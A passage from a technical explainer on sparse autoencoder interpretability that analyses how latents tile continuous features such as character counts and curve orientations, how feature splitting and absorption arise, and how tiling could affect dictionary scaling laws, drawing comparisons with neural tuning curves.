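because a wider field is a larger target for the path to hit. For a single variable, $r$ drops out, since every field has two edges however wide it is. For two variables, doubling the radius doubles the number of crossings. Broad fields therefore improve an on-off code only when the units represent several variables together.

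### Decoding a count from two latents

Real latents have graded activations, which allow much finer decoding. Gurnee and colleagues observed that the activations of neighbouring count latents follow a roughly sinusoidal pattern. In an idealised version, the two latents peak in the middle of their ranges, at 45 and 55 characters. For a count $c$ between the peaks, their activations are

$$z_1 = \rho \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi (c-45)}{20}\right), \qquad z_2 = \rho \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi (c-45)}{20}\right)$$

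where $\rho$ is the overall strength. Dividing one by the other removes $\rho$ and gives the count:

$$c = 45 + \frac{20}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{z_2}{z_1}\right)$$

If the activations are 0.81 and 0.59, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.73, its arctangent is 0.63, and the count is 49. With a strength of 1, the first latent's activation alone would fit a count of either 41 or 49, but the second latent is inactive at 41.

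Halving both latents' activations leaves the count at 49 and halves the strength. Two active latents can therefore encode both the activation's position on the curve and its distance from the origin. Gurnee and colleagues treat that distance as the model's confidence in its count. One latent can't separate position from distance, because a weak response could mean low confidence in a count at the latent's peak or high confidence in a count near the edge of its range.

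A latent's activation also changes little in response to small changes in the value near its own peak. Between 45 and 46 characters, the first latent's activation falls by about 1 per cent of its maximum, while the second's rises from zero to 16 per cent. Researchers often label a latent using the texts that activate it most strongly, and these texts therefore come from the part of its range where it distinguishes neighbouring values least. In the brain, though, the steepest part of a tuning curve isn't always the most informative. Yarrow and Seriès (2015) explain in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* that noise and the number of neurons can strongly affect which values a neuron helps to represent most precisely.

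In the example that led Gurnee and colleagues to these latents, both fired on the word "called", although the true count was 42, just below the second latent's range. The ranges are approximate, so the second latent may fire weakly at 42. Or Haiku may have overestimated the count by a few characters, which would be an ordinary error, since a probe's estimates are typically off by five.

### How wide should a tuning curve be?

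Neurons' responses vary even when an animal sees the same thing again, so the best width depends on this noise. Neuroscientists often measure precision with Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the value greatly changes the probabilities of the possible responses. Its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have.

Consider neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves of width $\sigma$ in each of $D$ variables. Let $F$ be the average number of spikes at a neuron's peak and $\rho_n$ the density of neurons. If spike counts are random and independent (Poisson noise), the Fisher information about one variable $s_1$ is

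$$J = \rho_n \int \frac{(\partial f / \partial s_1)^2}{f}\, ds = (2\pi)^{D/2} \rho_n F\, \sigma^{D-2}$$

where $f$ is the tuning curve. The exponent reflects two opposing effects. Narrower curves are steeper, so each active neuron provides information in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. But fewer neurons are active at any one value, in proportion to $\sigma^D$. Halving the width doubles the information for one variable, makes no difference for two, and halves it for three.

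Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived a general rule of this kind that doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curves or the distribution of spikes and that allows for some correlated noise. The rule assumes an unlimited range of values. For finite ranges, Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, found that narrower tuning improves accuracy for one or two variables, but that there is an optimal width for three or more.

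Even for one variable, tuning curves can be so narrow that values between them activate no neuron. According to *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, when only one of several variables matters, the best arrangement is narrow tuning for that variable, with enough overlap between the curves, and broad tuning for all the others. Haiku's count latents have roughly this form, since they respond to a limited range of counts across varied prose.

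That resemblance doesn't show that the same pressure produced them, because noise in latents differs from noise in neurons. Pouget, Denève and colleagues (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, concluded that whether narrow curves are better depends critically on how the noise covaries across neurons. If each neuron has some independent noise, combining the responses of many neurons averages it out. Latents have no independent noise, since the encoder computes them all from the same activation vector by a fixed rule.

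Suppose Haiku's internal estimate of the count is $c + e$, where $c$ is the true count and the error $e$ has a normal distribution with variance $v$. Every latent responds to $c + e$, so they all share the same error. Their combined Fisher information about the true count therefore can't exceed $1/v$, no matter how many latents there are or how narrow they are. If Haiku's estimate has a typical error of five characters, $v$ is 25 and the limit is $1/25$. Narrower latents may still reduce the autoencoder's penalty or reconstruction error, but they can't make Haiku's estimate more precise.

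### Wider ranges for larger counts

Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening ranges of Haiku's count latents to the way animals represent number. Neurons that prefer larger numbers tend to have wider tuning curves. The smallest difference animals can reliably detect also grows in proportion to the quantity, which is known as Weber's law, so they find it harder to tell 20 objects from 21 than 2 from 3.

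Widening alone doesn't establish Weber's law. Haiku builds its count partly from an average token length of about four characters, with corrections for longer and shorter tokens. If each token added a small independent error, the total error would grow with the square root of the count, so it would be about 1.4 times as large at 100 characters as at 50. Under Weber's law, it would be twice as large.

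The training data could also contribute. Every line that reaches 140 characters passes through all the smaller counts, but most lines end long before 140. Small counts are more common, so a dictionary gains more from representing them finely. Gurnee and colleagues propose another explanation, that the start of the line is a natural anchor for the latents.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The closest match to a biological population code in an artificial network is a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curved lines. Each has a bell-shaped tuning curve around a preferred orientation, and as an image rotates, one neuron stops firing while another starts. The neurons tolerate changes in colour, brightness and radius. Their activations reached 24 standard deviations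 above average on drawings made for the experiment.

These neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when the line is more tightly curved, because a tight curve itself contains more orientations. The ten tuning curves leave gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to double-curve detectors, other neurons that respond to two very different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of layer 3b where the curve detectors are concentrated. Some of its latents closely matched the known curve-detector neurons, and others filled gaps in the orientations those neurons cover. One neuron that responded to curves in two orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

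Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of that latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose. The network was the same throughout, so the change came from how the autoencoders were trained. The experiment covers only one neuron and doesn't show whether the stronger penalty revealed a division already in the network or imposed one.

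In June 2026, Fel and colleagues reported that the neurons and latents for curves all read from one continuous manifold. They used a block-sparse featurizer, a dictionary whose units are small groups of directions that switch on together. One group of 16 directions was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole manifold.

As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the group's contribution traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into harmonics, where the $\omega$-th harmonic repeats $\omega$ times per turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. To check that the higher harmonics weren't artifacts, they replaced everything beyond the first with noise of equal energy and passed the result through the same group. The real second and third harmonics were more than 300 times as strong as those from the noise.

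A ring of tuned neurons would produce such harmonics by itself. If identical bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of $s$ radians are spaced evenly around the circle, the neurons' joint activity also traces a closed loop, and the variance in its $\omega$-th harmonic is proportional to $e^{-\omega^2 s^2}$. With $s$ set to 20 degrees, the shares come close to those that Fel and colleagues measured in the network's own response:

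| Harmonic | Ring of tuned neurons | InceptionV1's own response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 16% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 7.4% |

The width of 20 degrees was chosen to fit, but it agrees with separate evidence. A bell curve of that width falls to 8 per cent of its peak at 45 degrees, and Cammarata and colleagues found that a neuron is close to its firing threshold when a curve is about 45 degrees off its preferred orientation. The match is only approximate, because the network's response may include neurons besides the ten curve detectors. Still, the match suggests that the continuous manifold and the row of tuned neurons are two descriptions of the same activity.

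Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of autoencoder latents "an artifact of the featurizer". That is plausible for the exact number of latents, but not for the division of the manifold, which the neurons already make. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a less technical account by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes the neurons as also giving a fragmented view of the manifold. But the neurons are working parts of the network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) traced how the weights produce the responses of curve neurons, and built artificial curve neurons on the same principles whose responses approximate those of the originals.

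### Do the widths come from the network or the autoencoder?

Unlike a neuron's tuning, which affects the signals it sends to other neurons, a latent's tuning doesn't affect the language model, which runs the same whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder on it. The residual stream also has no privileged coordinates, so Haiku's count latents don't correspond to ready-made units like the curve neurons. The latents' tuning widths could therefore reflect the sparsity penalty, the shape of the encoder or the number of latents available. In the Llama experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, different types of autoencoder produced differently shaped receptive fields for the same days of the week.

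Some evidence from Haiku suggests that the network contributes to the widening. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for character count without a sparsity penalty on latents, and the probes' ranges also widen with the count, so the penalty is unlikely to be the only cause. The data could still play a part, since small counts may have been more common in the probes' training too. The probes' similarity patterns also become sharper over the first few layers as the model refines its estimate, so at least part of the width depends on what the network has computed.

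Dictionaries of different sizes had count latents with very similar receptive fields. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the division is in some sense canonical. The similarity suggests that dictionary size doesn't determine how wide the receptive fields are, but it could also come from a bias shared by crosscoders trained in the same way.

Tiling also occurs in Haiku's own computation. Several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, help to estimate how many characters remain on the line, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end. One head alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the others vary over different ranges, so the sum of all the heads' outputs separates all the distances. However, the widths of these heads' responses don't explain the widths of the latents.

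Plotting the tuning curves against distance along the manifold would help to separate the two influences. Suppose the curve of average activations advances by $a'(c)$ per character at count $c$, and every latent covers the same distance $w$ along it. A latent then covers about

$$\frac{w}{a'(c)}$$

characters. If the ranges became equal when measured by distance, the widening would come from the network's spacing of the counts, while the autoencoder could still have set $w$. A further plot against the probe's estimate of the count would show how much of the apparent width comes from errors in that estimate, since averaging over tokens with the same true count blurs the tuning curves.

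Another test would keep Haiku's activations fixed and retrain the dictionary with different penalties and encoders, on data with equal numbers of tokens at every count. If the latents' widths changed with the penalty, they would reflect the method. If not, they would more likely reflect the network. To test the boundaries between latents, researchers could move the count along the manifold in small steps, as others have done with the days of the week in Llama. If Haiku's later activity changed abruptly at a boundary, that boundary would probably be in the network itself. A smooth change would more likely mean that the boundary came from the autoencoder.

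## Is the splitting seen in larger dictionaries a finer tiling or a finer hierarchy?

The splitting can be either, but the best-measured cases in language models are hierarchies. Finer tiling is clearest on synthetic data, where larger autoencoders cut a circle into narrower pieces. In Haiku, the ranges of character counts that latents cover stayed about the same across dictionary sizes.

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on the same layer. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents there were three, one firing mostly on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. The tokeniser would have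 merged two adjacent digits into one token, so after a single digit the model predicts something other than a digit.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a network might have many specific features in tight clusters. A small dictionary would summarise each cluster with one broad latent, and a larger one would have separate latents for its members. They also raised the possibility that some features are manifolds, which no finite list of directions describes uniquely. If temperature is such a feature, a small dictionary might have one latent for cold and one for heat. Larger dictionaries could add latents for cool and warm, then divide those again, with no natural place to stop.

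### Absorption

Hierarchies can produce splits without any continuous quantity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) say that two features form a hierarchy when the child never occurs without the parent, as with "short" (the child) and "starts with S" (the parent). They trained an autoencoder with four latents on four synthetic features with perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the child's latent learned the sum of both directions and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, an effect they call feature absorption.

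The L1 penalty favors absorption for the same reason it favors tiling. If two orthogonal features both have strength 1, separate latents need a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum needs only 1.41. Getting this reduction on a circle requires an extra latent, but in a hierarchy the child's own latent can point along the sum every time it fires.

Chanin and colleagues found a real example of absorption in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which activates a latent specific to that word. The specific latent's component in the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the specific latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting it to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.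 This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

A strong penalty can also remove the specific latents and leave the general one. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are active together, and each adds a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. Using a latent for each child leaves no error, while using only the parent's latent leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, the parent alone is cheaper when

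$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) derives this boundary and also calls the outcome absorption, although here the parent absorbs the children. In dictionaries for Pythia-160m, the gap between parent and child decoder directions followed the predicted order across families of related words. Random groups of siblings didn't show this pattern. This is good evidence of hierarchical structure, but the comparison didn't include ordered quantities such as years.

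### Stitching dictionaries together

A larger dictionary also contains latents that aren't finer versions of latents in the smaller one. Bussmann and Leask separated the two groups in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by adding each latent from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary in turn to a dictionary of 768. A latent with new information should lower the reconstruction error, while one that repeats existing information should raise it, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice.

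Decoder directions predicted fairly well whether a latent from the larger dictionary would lower or raise the error. Of the 657 latents with a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary, 628 lowered the error. Of the 879 more similar ones, 598 raised it. The dissimilar group included a latent for "make sure", which had no close counterpart among the smaller dictionary's 768 latents.

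In a second step, Bussmann and Leask replaced latents in the smaller dictionary with similar latents from the larger one. Most swaps reduced the number of active latents, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) applied both steps to GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 12,288 latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some of the replacements resembled several of the old latents, so splitting doesn't always follow a tree in which each latent has one parent.

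Stitching can't distinguish tiling from hierarchy, because a narrower tile and a sub-concept can both point in nearly the same direction as the latent they replace. If the number of evenly spaced latents on a circle increases from 8 to 24, every new direction lies within 22.5 degrees of an old one. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.92, so stitching counts all 24 as finer versions of the old latents. On a curve that bends through many dimensions, a new tile could lie more than 45 degrees from every old direction. Stitching would then count it as new information even if the smaller dictionary already covered part of the same manifold.

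### Matryoshka training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a remedy for hierarchies. Let $\hat{x}_m$ be the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss adds up the errors for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words, including the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had a general latent that still fired on "Lily", alongside latents for individual names. If the general latent stopped firing on "Lily", the innermost dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, and no outer latent could correct the error.

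In Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of 65,536 latents with an average of 40 active, the absorption rate was 0.05 with Matryoshka training and 0.49 with ordinary BatchTopK. Matryoshka training used one latent for each first letter instead of three, but it reconstructed slightly less of the variance (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer. *Tree SAE* (2026) presents another design for learning hierarchies. Preserving general latents or arranging them in a tree does not ensure that the same ones appear in another training run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out this limitation in Matryoshka training.

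Nesting might also discourage tiling if the innermost dictionary already has enough latents to capture a whole manifold. But if it has only one latent for all weekdays, the outer latents must represent the differences between days, and they can do that by tiling. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka autoencoders in their Llama test, but the averaged result doesn't show whether nesting helps.

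### Telling the cases apart

Five questions can help to separate tiling from hierarchy. The last column lists where researchers have looked for each pattern in real dictionaries.

| Question | Finer hierarchy | Finer tiling | Real dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pieces have a natural order? | Usually not | Yes | Years, days, character count and others |
| Do neighbours overlap smoothly? | No, boundaries are sharp | Usually | Years, character count and others |
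| What happens to the cut points as width grows? | Old cuts stay and gain sub-cuts | Cuts shift | Character count |
| Does a parent latent survive? | It can, sometimes with gaps | Narrower latents tend to replace it | First letters, cities and species |
| Which pieces fire together? | Siblings rarely do | Neighbours do, distant pieces don't | Manifolds and hierarchies, in separate studies |

Any order we see among the latents' concepts should also appear in the network's geometry, since people can put almost any set of concepts in order. Overlap between latents is a second clue. Zhang and colleagues define splitting as the replacement of a broad latent by specific ones that cover the same inputs with almost no overlap. A typical tiling doesn't fit that definition, because neighbouring latents share part of their range. Shattering does fit it, so a lack of overlap doesn't rule out a manifold.

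In a finer tiling, going from eight evenly spaced latents on a circle to twelve reduces the spacing from 45 degrees to 30, so at most four of the original eight positions can survive. In a hierarchy, all the old boundaries could stay in place. Doubling the number of latents is a poor test, because 16 evenly spaced latents can keep all eight old positions and add one in each gap. Boundaries can also stay in place because of how the network represents the feature, for example if it stores the days of the week in separate clusters.

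A missing parent latent may result from how sparse the dictionary is. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) followed a latent for words that start with "a" through dictionaries of increasing width. Its accuracy as a detector fell at first, as more specific latents appeared, and then recovered in the largest dictionaries. When the researchers matched the sparsity of the smaller dictionaries to that of the largest, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Comparisons across widths should therefore hold L0 fixed where possible.

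A parent latent in a small dictionary may not correspond to a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one latent. A split in a larger dictionary would then undo that mistake.

Co-activation can help distinguish a finer tiling from a finer hierarchy. On a circle with eight latents and the ideal sparse code, each latent fires on a quarter of the points. When one is active, each of its two neighbours is active half the time, twice as often as by chance, and the other five are never active. Latents for mutually exclusive sub-concepts would not fire together. A comment on Bussmann and Leask's post proposed a simpler version of this test, which treats latents that often fire together as spanning a subspace and those that rarely do as alternatives in a hierarchy. Shattering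 is hard to classify this way because its latents also rarely fire together.

Continued splitting is also weak evidence for a manifold. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested autoencoders on a small network whose task had a limited number of meaningful features. The measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 weight was 0.1 or 1, but kept rising when the weight was 0.01.

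Some splits follow neither pattern. The survey reports that in GPT-2 small, at least ten latents share information about the order of two names in a sentence. This information has only two possible values, and the latents fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning. Changing each latent's activation separately would help show whether the latents have different roles in the model.

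### The letter L, temperature and the days of the week

In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This split is clearly hierarchical because nothing lies between the two cases, a token can't start with both, and a larger dictionary could divide the lower-case tokens by word without moving the boundary.

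To detect such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the best latent and then added more, one at a time. Adding the second latent clearly improved the F1 score for the letter L but made little difference for N. Tiling would also produce such an improvement, because several latents that each cover part of a range detect the whole range better than one does.

Temperature is a good example of tiling because it has a natural order, with Goodfire's example latents for cold and extreme heat at opposite ends. But these examples don't show that a larger dictionary tiles temperature more finely. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of two widths on the same layer, so someone could run the same sentences through both and check whether the temperature ranges that latents respond to shrink or shift.

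The days of the week fit both explanations, because they are sub-concepts of "weekday" but also have a cyclic order. Bussmann and Leask reported that a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents had a latent for weekdays in general, while a dictionary of 49,152 had latents for individual days. They also found latents that respond to several days. The general latent's direction was close to the average of the individual latents' directions, as we would expect from a parent latent or from hedging. If GPT-2 stores the days in separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama, splitting along the week should stop at seven latents.

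### Three latents for the same character range

Gurnee and colleagues took the similar ranges across dictionary sizes as evidence that larger dictionaries don't tile Haiku's character count ever more finely. But they did find another kind of splitting among three latents that all fire at counts of about 20 to 45 characters. One fires at every line width, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more at positions close to the line's limit.

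At a count of 20 to 45, a line close to the limit is narrow. The two selective latents therefore prefer opposite ends of a second variable, line width. Width gives these two latents an order, so they may be tiles on a surface with two coordinates, count and width. By character count alone, the latents would seem to form a hierarchy, because they have no order and the general one looks like a surviving parent.

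Absorption doesn't explain this split well, because a character count of 30 doesn't imply any particular line width. Composition, a mechanism described by Leask and colleagues, fits better. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of them active at a time. With nine latents, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent and use only one at a time. Ten ranges of character count and five of line width would take 15 separate latents or 50 combined ones. A larger dictionary could therefore keep adding latents for character count without making any of the ranges narrower.

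Leask and colleagues also took such combinations apart by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. The same method could test whether Haiku's selective latents contain separate directions for count and width. Gurnee and colleagues' synthetic text already varies both, so researchers could also plot each latent's activation against count and width together. Gradual changes with width would favour tiling, while a sharp boundary would suggest that the latents distinguish separate kinds of line.

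## Does tiling distort the scaling laws of sparse autoencoders?

In theory, tiling could badly distort the scaling laws of sparse autoencoders, but nobody has shown this in a trained dictionary. If additional latents keep lowering the loss by covering common manifolds more finely, a dictionary can grow a hundredfold and follow a smooth scaling law while finding far fewer than a hundred times as many features. One-dimensional manifolds, such as the curves for years or character counts, are unlikely to cause this, but manifolds with several intrinsic dimensions might.

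### The power law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders to convergence on activations from about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They measured the squared error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, and fitted it with

$$L(N,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,N^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider. Its exponent is 0.16 when 32 latents are active ($k = 32$) and 0.22 when 128 are ($k = 128$), so ten times as many latents cut this term by 31 and 40 per cent respectively. The second term doesn't depend on width. It is about 0.20 at $k = 32$ and 0.18 at $k = 128$.

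The scaling law describes reconstruction error, not the number of features. In the extreme case of tiling, an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ would place latents densely in all directions. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly but would have no interesting structure.

A dictionary's width isn't a count of features either, partly because many latents in large dictionaries never fire. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Over a sample of ten million tokens, 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the latents, respectively, did not fire. The widest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Gao and colleagues later reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in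 a dictionary of 16 million. But even live latents outnumber features if several of them tile one manifold.

### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues treat a dictionary as a fixed number of latents, $N$, to divide among features. They took the mathematics from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which is about how a neural network should divide a limited capacity among many separate tasks.

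Let $p_i$ be the fraction of activations that contain feature $i$, with the most common feature first, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. Training then has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits up this way only under strong assumptions. Each latent must fire for only one feature and have a decoder direction inside that feature's subspace, and the subspaces must be perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption breaks the first condition and superposition breaks the last. The sparsity penalty must also be a sum over latents, as the L1 and L0 penalties are. Under TopK, all the features in an activation must share $k$ active latents, so the model doesn't apply directly to the dictionaries Gao and colleagues used to fit their scaling law.

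If every feature is a single direction, the answer is simple. One latent is enough for each, so the dictionary covers the $N$ most common features and $D(N) = N$, where the discovery count $D(N)$ is the number of features with at least one latent. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies follow a power law,

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

The features still missing then have a total frequency proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, and the loss falls towards its minimum at that rate. The loss can therefore follow a power law without any manifolds. Templeton and colleagues' results fit this picture in one respect, since their dictionaries acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of the concepts' frequency.

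Now suppose every feature is a manifold on which more latents always help a little, with $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the best division of the budget, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so the next latent must be worth the same everywhere:

$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

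The dictionary represents features only up to the rank where $n_i$ drops to about 1. The effect of increasing $N$ depends on whether $\gamma$ is below or above 1.

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the common features take a shrinking share of the budget. Discoveries grow in proportion to width:

$$D(N) \approx \frac{\beta - \alpha}{1+\beta}\, N$$

The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, just as it does without manifolds, but the autoencoder can still represent far fewer features than it has latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, for instance, half of the latents go to features that already have one.

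If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it gets. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the most common feature takes about 30 per cent of the latents in a very wide dictionary, the second 12 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$, and discoveries fall behind:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

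For these values the exponent is $1.1/1.5 = 0.73$, so a dictionary with 10,000 times as many latents represents only about 860 times as many features.

In both cases the exponent of the loss is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a measured scaling curve alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. For example, an exponent of 0.18 could come from a long tail of rare features or from slow progress on common manifolds.

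A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the loss on the most common feature fell as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of latents $n$ that represent it, and every other feature needed just one latent. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. The last latent on the manifold must reduce the loss as much as the last of the $D$ features discovered, so $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. This gives 2.9 million features for $\beta = 0.05$ and 3.3 million for $\beta = 0.1$, consistent with the simulation.

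Brill tested the division of capacity on artificial data, using a simple nearest-neighbour model with $\alpha = 1$ and the counterpart of $\beta$ equal to 0.5, which is in the troublesome regime. Among 2,000 random ways of dividing the capacity, the best ones lay close to the predicted optimum. But Brill told the model which cluster each data point belonged to, and fixed the division by formula when measuring the scaling curves, so the test supports the mathematics without showing that gradient descent would find the same division. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent sometimes didn't find it, because autoencoders trained on manifolds of varying radius stopped adding useful latents at about twice the ambient dimension.

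### Which manifolds have a low β?

In Brill's version of the model, $\beta = c/m$ for a manifold of intrinsic dimension $m$, where $c$ is at least 2 if the approximation is piecewise constant and at least 4 if it is piecewise linear. The dimension is in the denominator because halving the distance between neighbouring pieces takes $2^m$ times as many pieces.

For an ideal sparse coder on a circle, the excess L1 penalty falls as $1/n^2$, which agrees with the lower figure. This makes $\beta$ equal to 2, well above any plausible $\alpha$. With $c = 2$, a manifold takes up a fixed share of the dictionary only if its intrinsic dimension exceeds $2/\alpha$, which is four when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Years, temperatures and character counts each have an intrinsic dimension of one, which is below that threshold.

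This seems to conflict with the slopes of about 0.05 that Michaud and colleagues measured on toy spheres, but they fitted those slopes to the total loss, which includes a minimum that no number of latents can remove. Adding a constant to $L(n)$ doesn't change where the next latent should go, so the allocation depends only on how fast the removable part of the loss falls. For a sphere in eight dimensions, which has a seven-dimensional surface, the removable part falls with an exponent of about $2/7$, or 0.29. When that part is a sixth of the total loss, the total falls with a slope of about 0.05.

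Such a sphere would still be troublesome at $\alpha = 0.5$, but less so. Increasing the number of latents 10,000-fold increases the number of features found about 630-fold when $\beta = 0.05$ and about 2,700-fold when $\beta = 0.29$.

Even in the harmless regime, an ideal coder would give a common curve many latents. For a circle that is the $i$-th most common feature in a dictionary that has discovered $D$ features, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a penalty weight of 0.1, balancing the gains gives about $0.9\sqrt{D/i}$ latents. If the circle were the thousandth most common feature, it would get about 90 latents in a dictionary with ten million discovered features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten for Haiku's character count in a crosscoder with ten million latents. The count may be rarer than the thousandth most common feature, or may add less to the activation than it would in the model, where every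 feature has the same strength. But ten is low enough to suggest that real training stops tiling curves earlier than an ideal coder would.

### Estimating α

The other exponent describes how quickly features get rarer, which is hard to measure without a list of features. Michaud and colleagues used latents as a stand-in. They ranked the latents in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as a power of rank, with a slope of $-0.74$ in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ in one of about 32,000. They say these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

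This reading doesn't follow from the model's definition. If $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes give an $\alpha$ of $-0.26$ and $-0.43$. A negative $\alpha$ can't hold for an unlimited list of features, because the frequencies would add up to infinity and so would the average number of features in an activation, so the curve would have to steepen among rarer features. But if a negative $\alpha$ is taken at face value over the measured range, it is below any positive $\beta$, and the number of features discovered would keep up with width.

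Neither interpretation is reliable, because tiling flattens the curve. Suppose a feature occurs on 10 per cent of tokens and 100 latents tile it, with two active at a time. Each latent then fires on 0.2 per cent of tokens, so one very common feature appears in the ranking as 100 moderately rare ones. Feature absorption and latents for combinations of features also distort the frequencies.

The difference between the two slopes suggests that something like this happens. If a wider dictionary only added latents for rarer features, the first 10,000 latents would stay the same, and so would their slope. But the slope was shallower in the wider dictionary. The two dictionaries may also differ in sparsity, which would affect how often latents fire, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

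The measured frequencies are evidence against the most extreme version of the problem, in which all features are manifolds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the most common feature would then take up about 5,300 latents in a dictionary of 16,000, and the whole dictionary would find only about 540 features. If the latents on each manifold fired equally often, frequency would drop by only about a fifth between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. The measured slope of $-0.74$ implies a thirtyfold drop over the same range. A single dominant manifold is harder to exclude this way. Frequency would fall steeply and then stay flat for nearly 12,000 latents, but a straight line fitted to that curve could still have a substantial slope, so the curve's shape is more informative than its slope.

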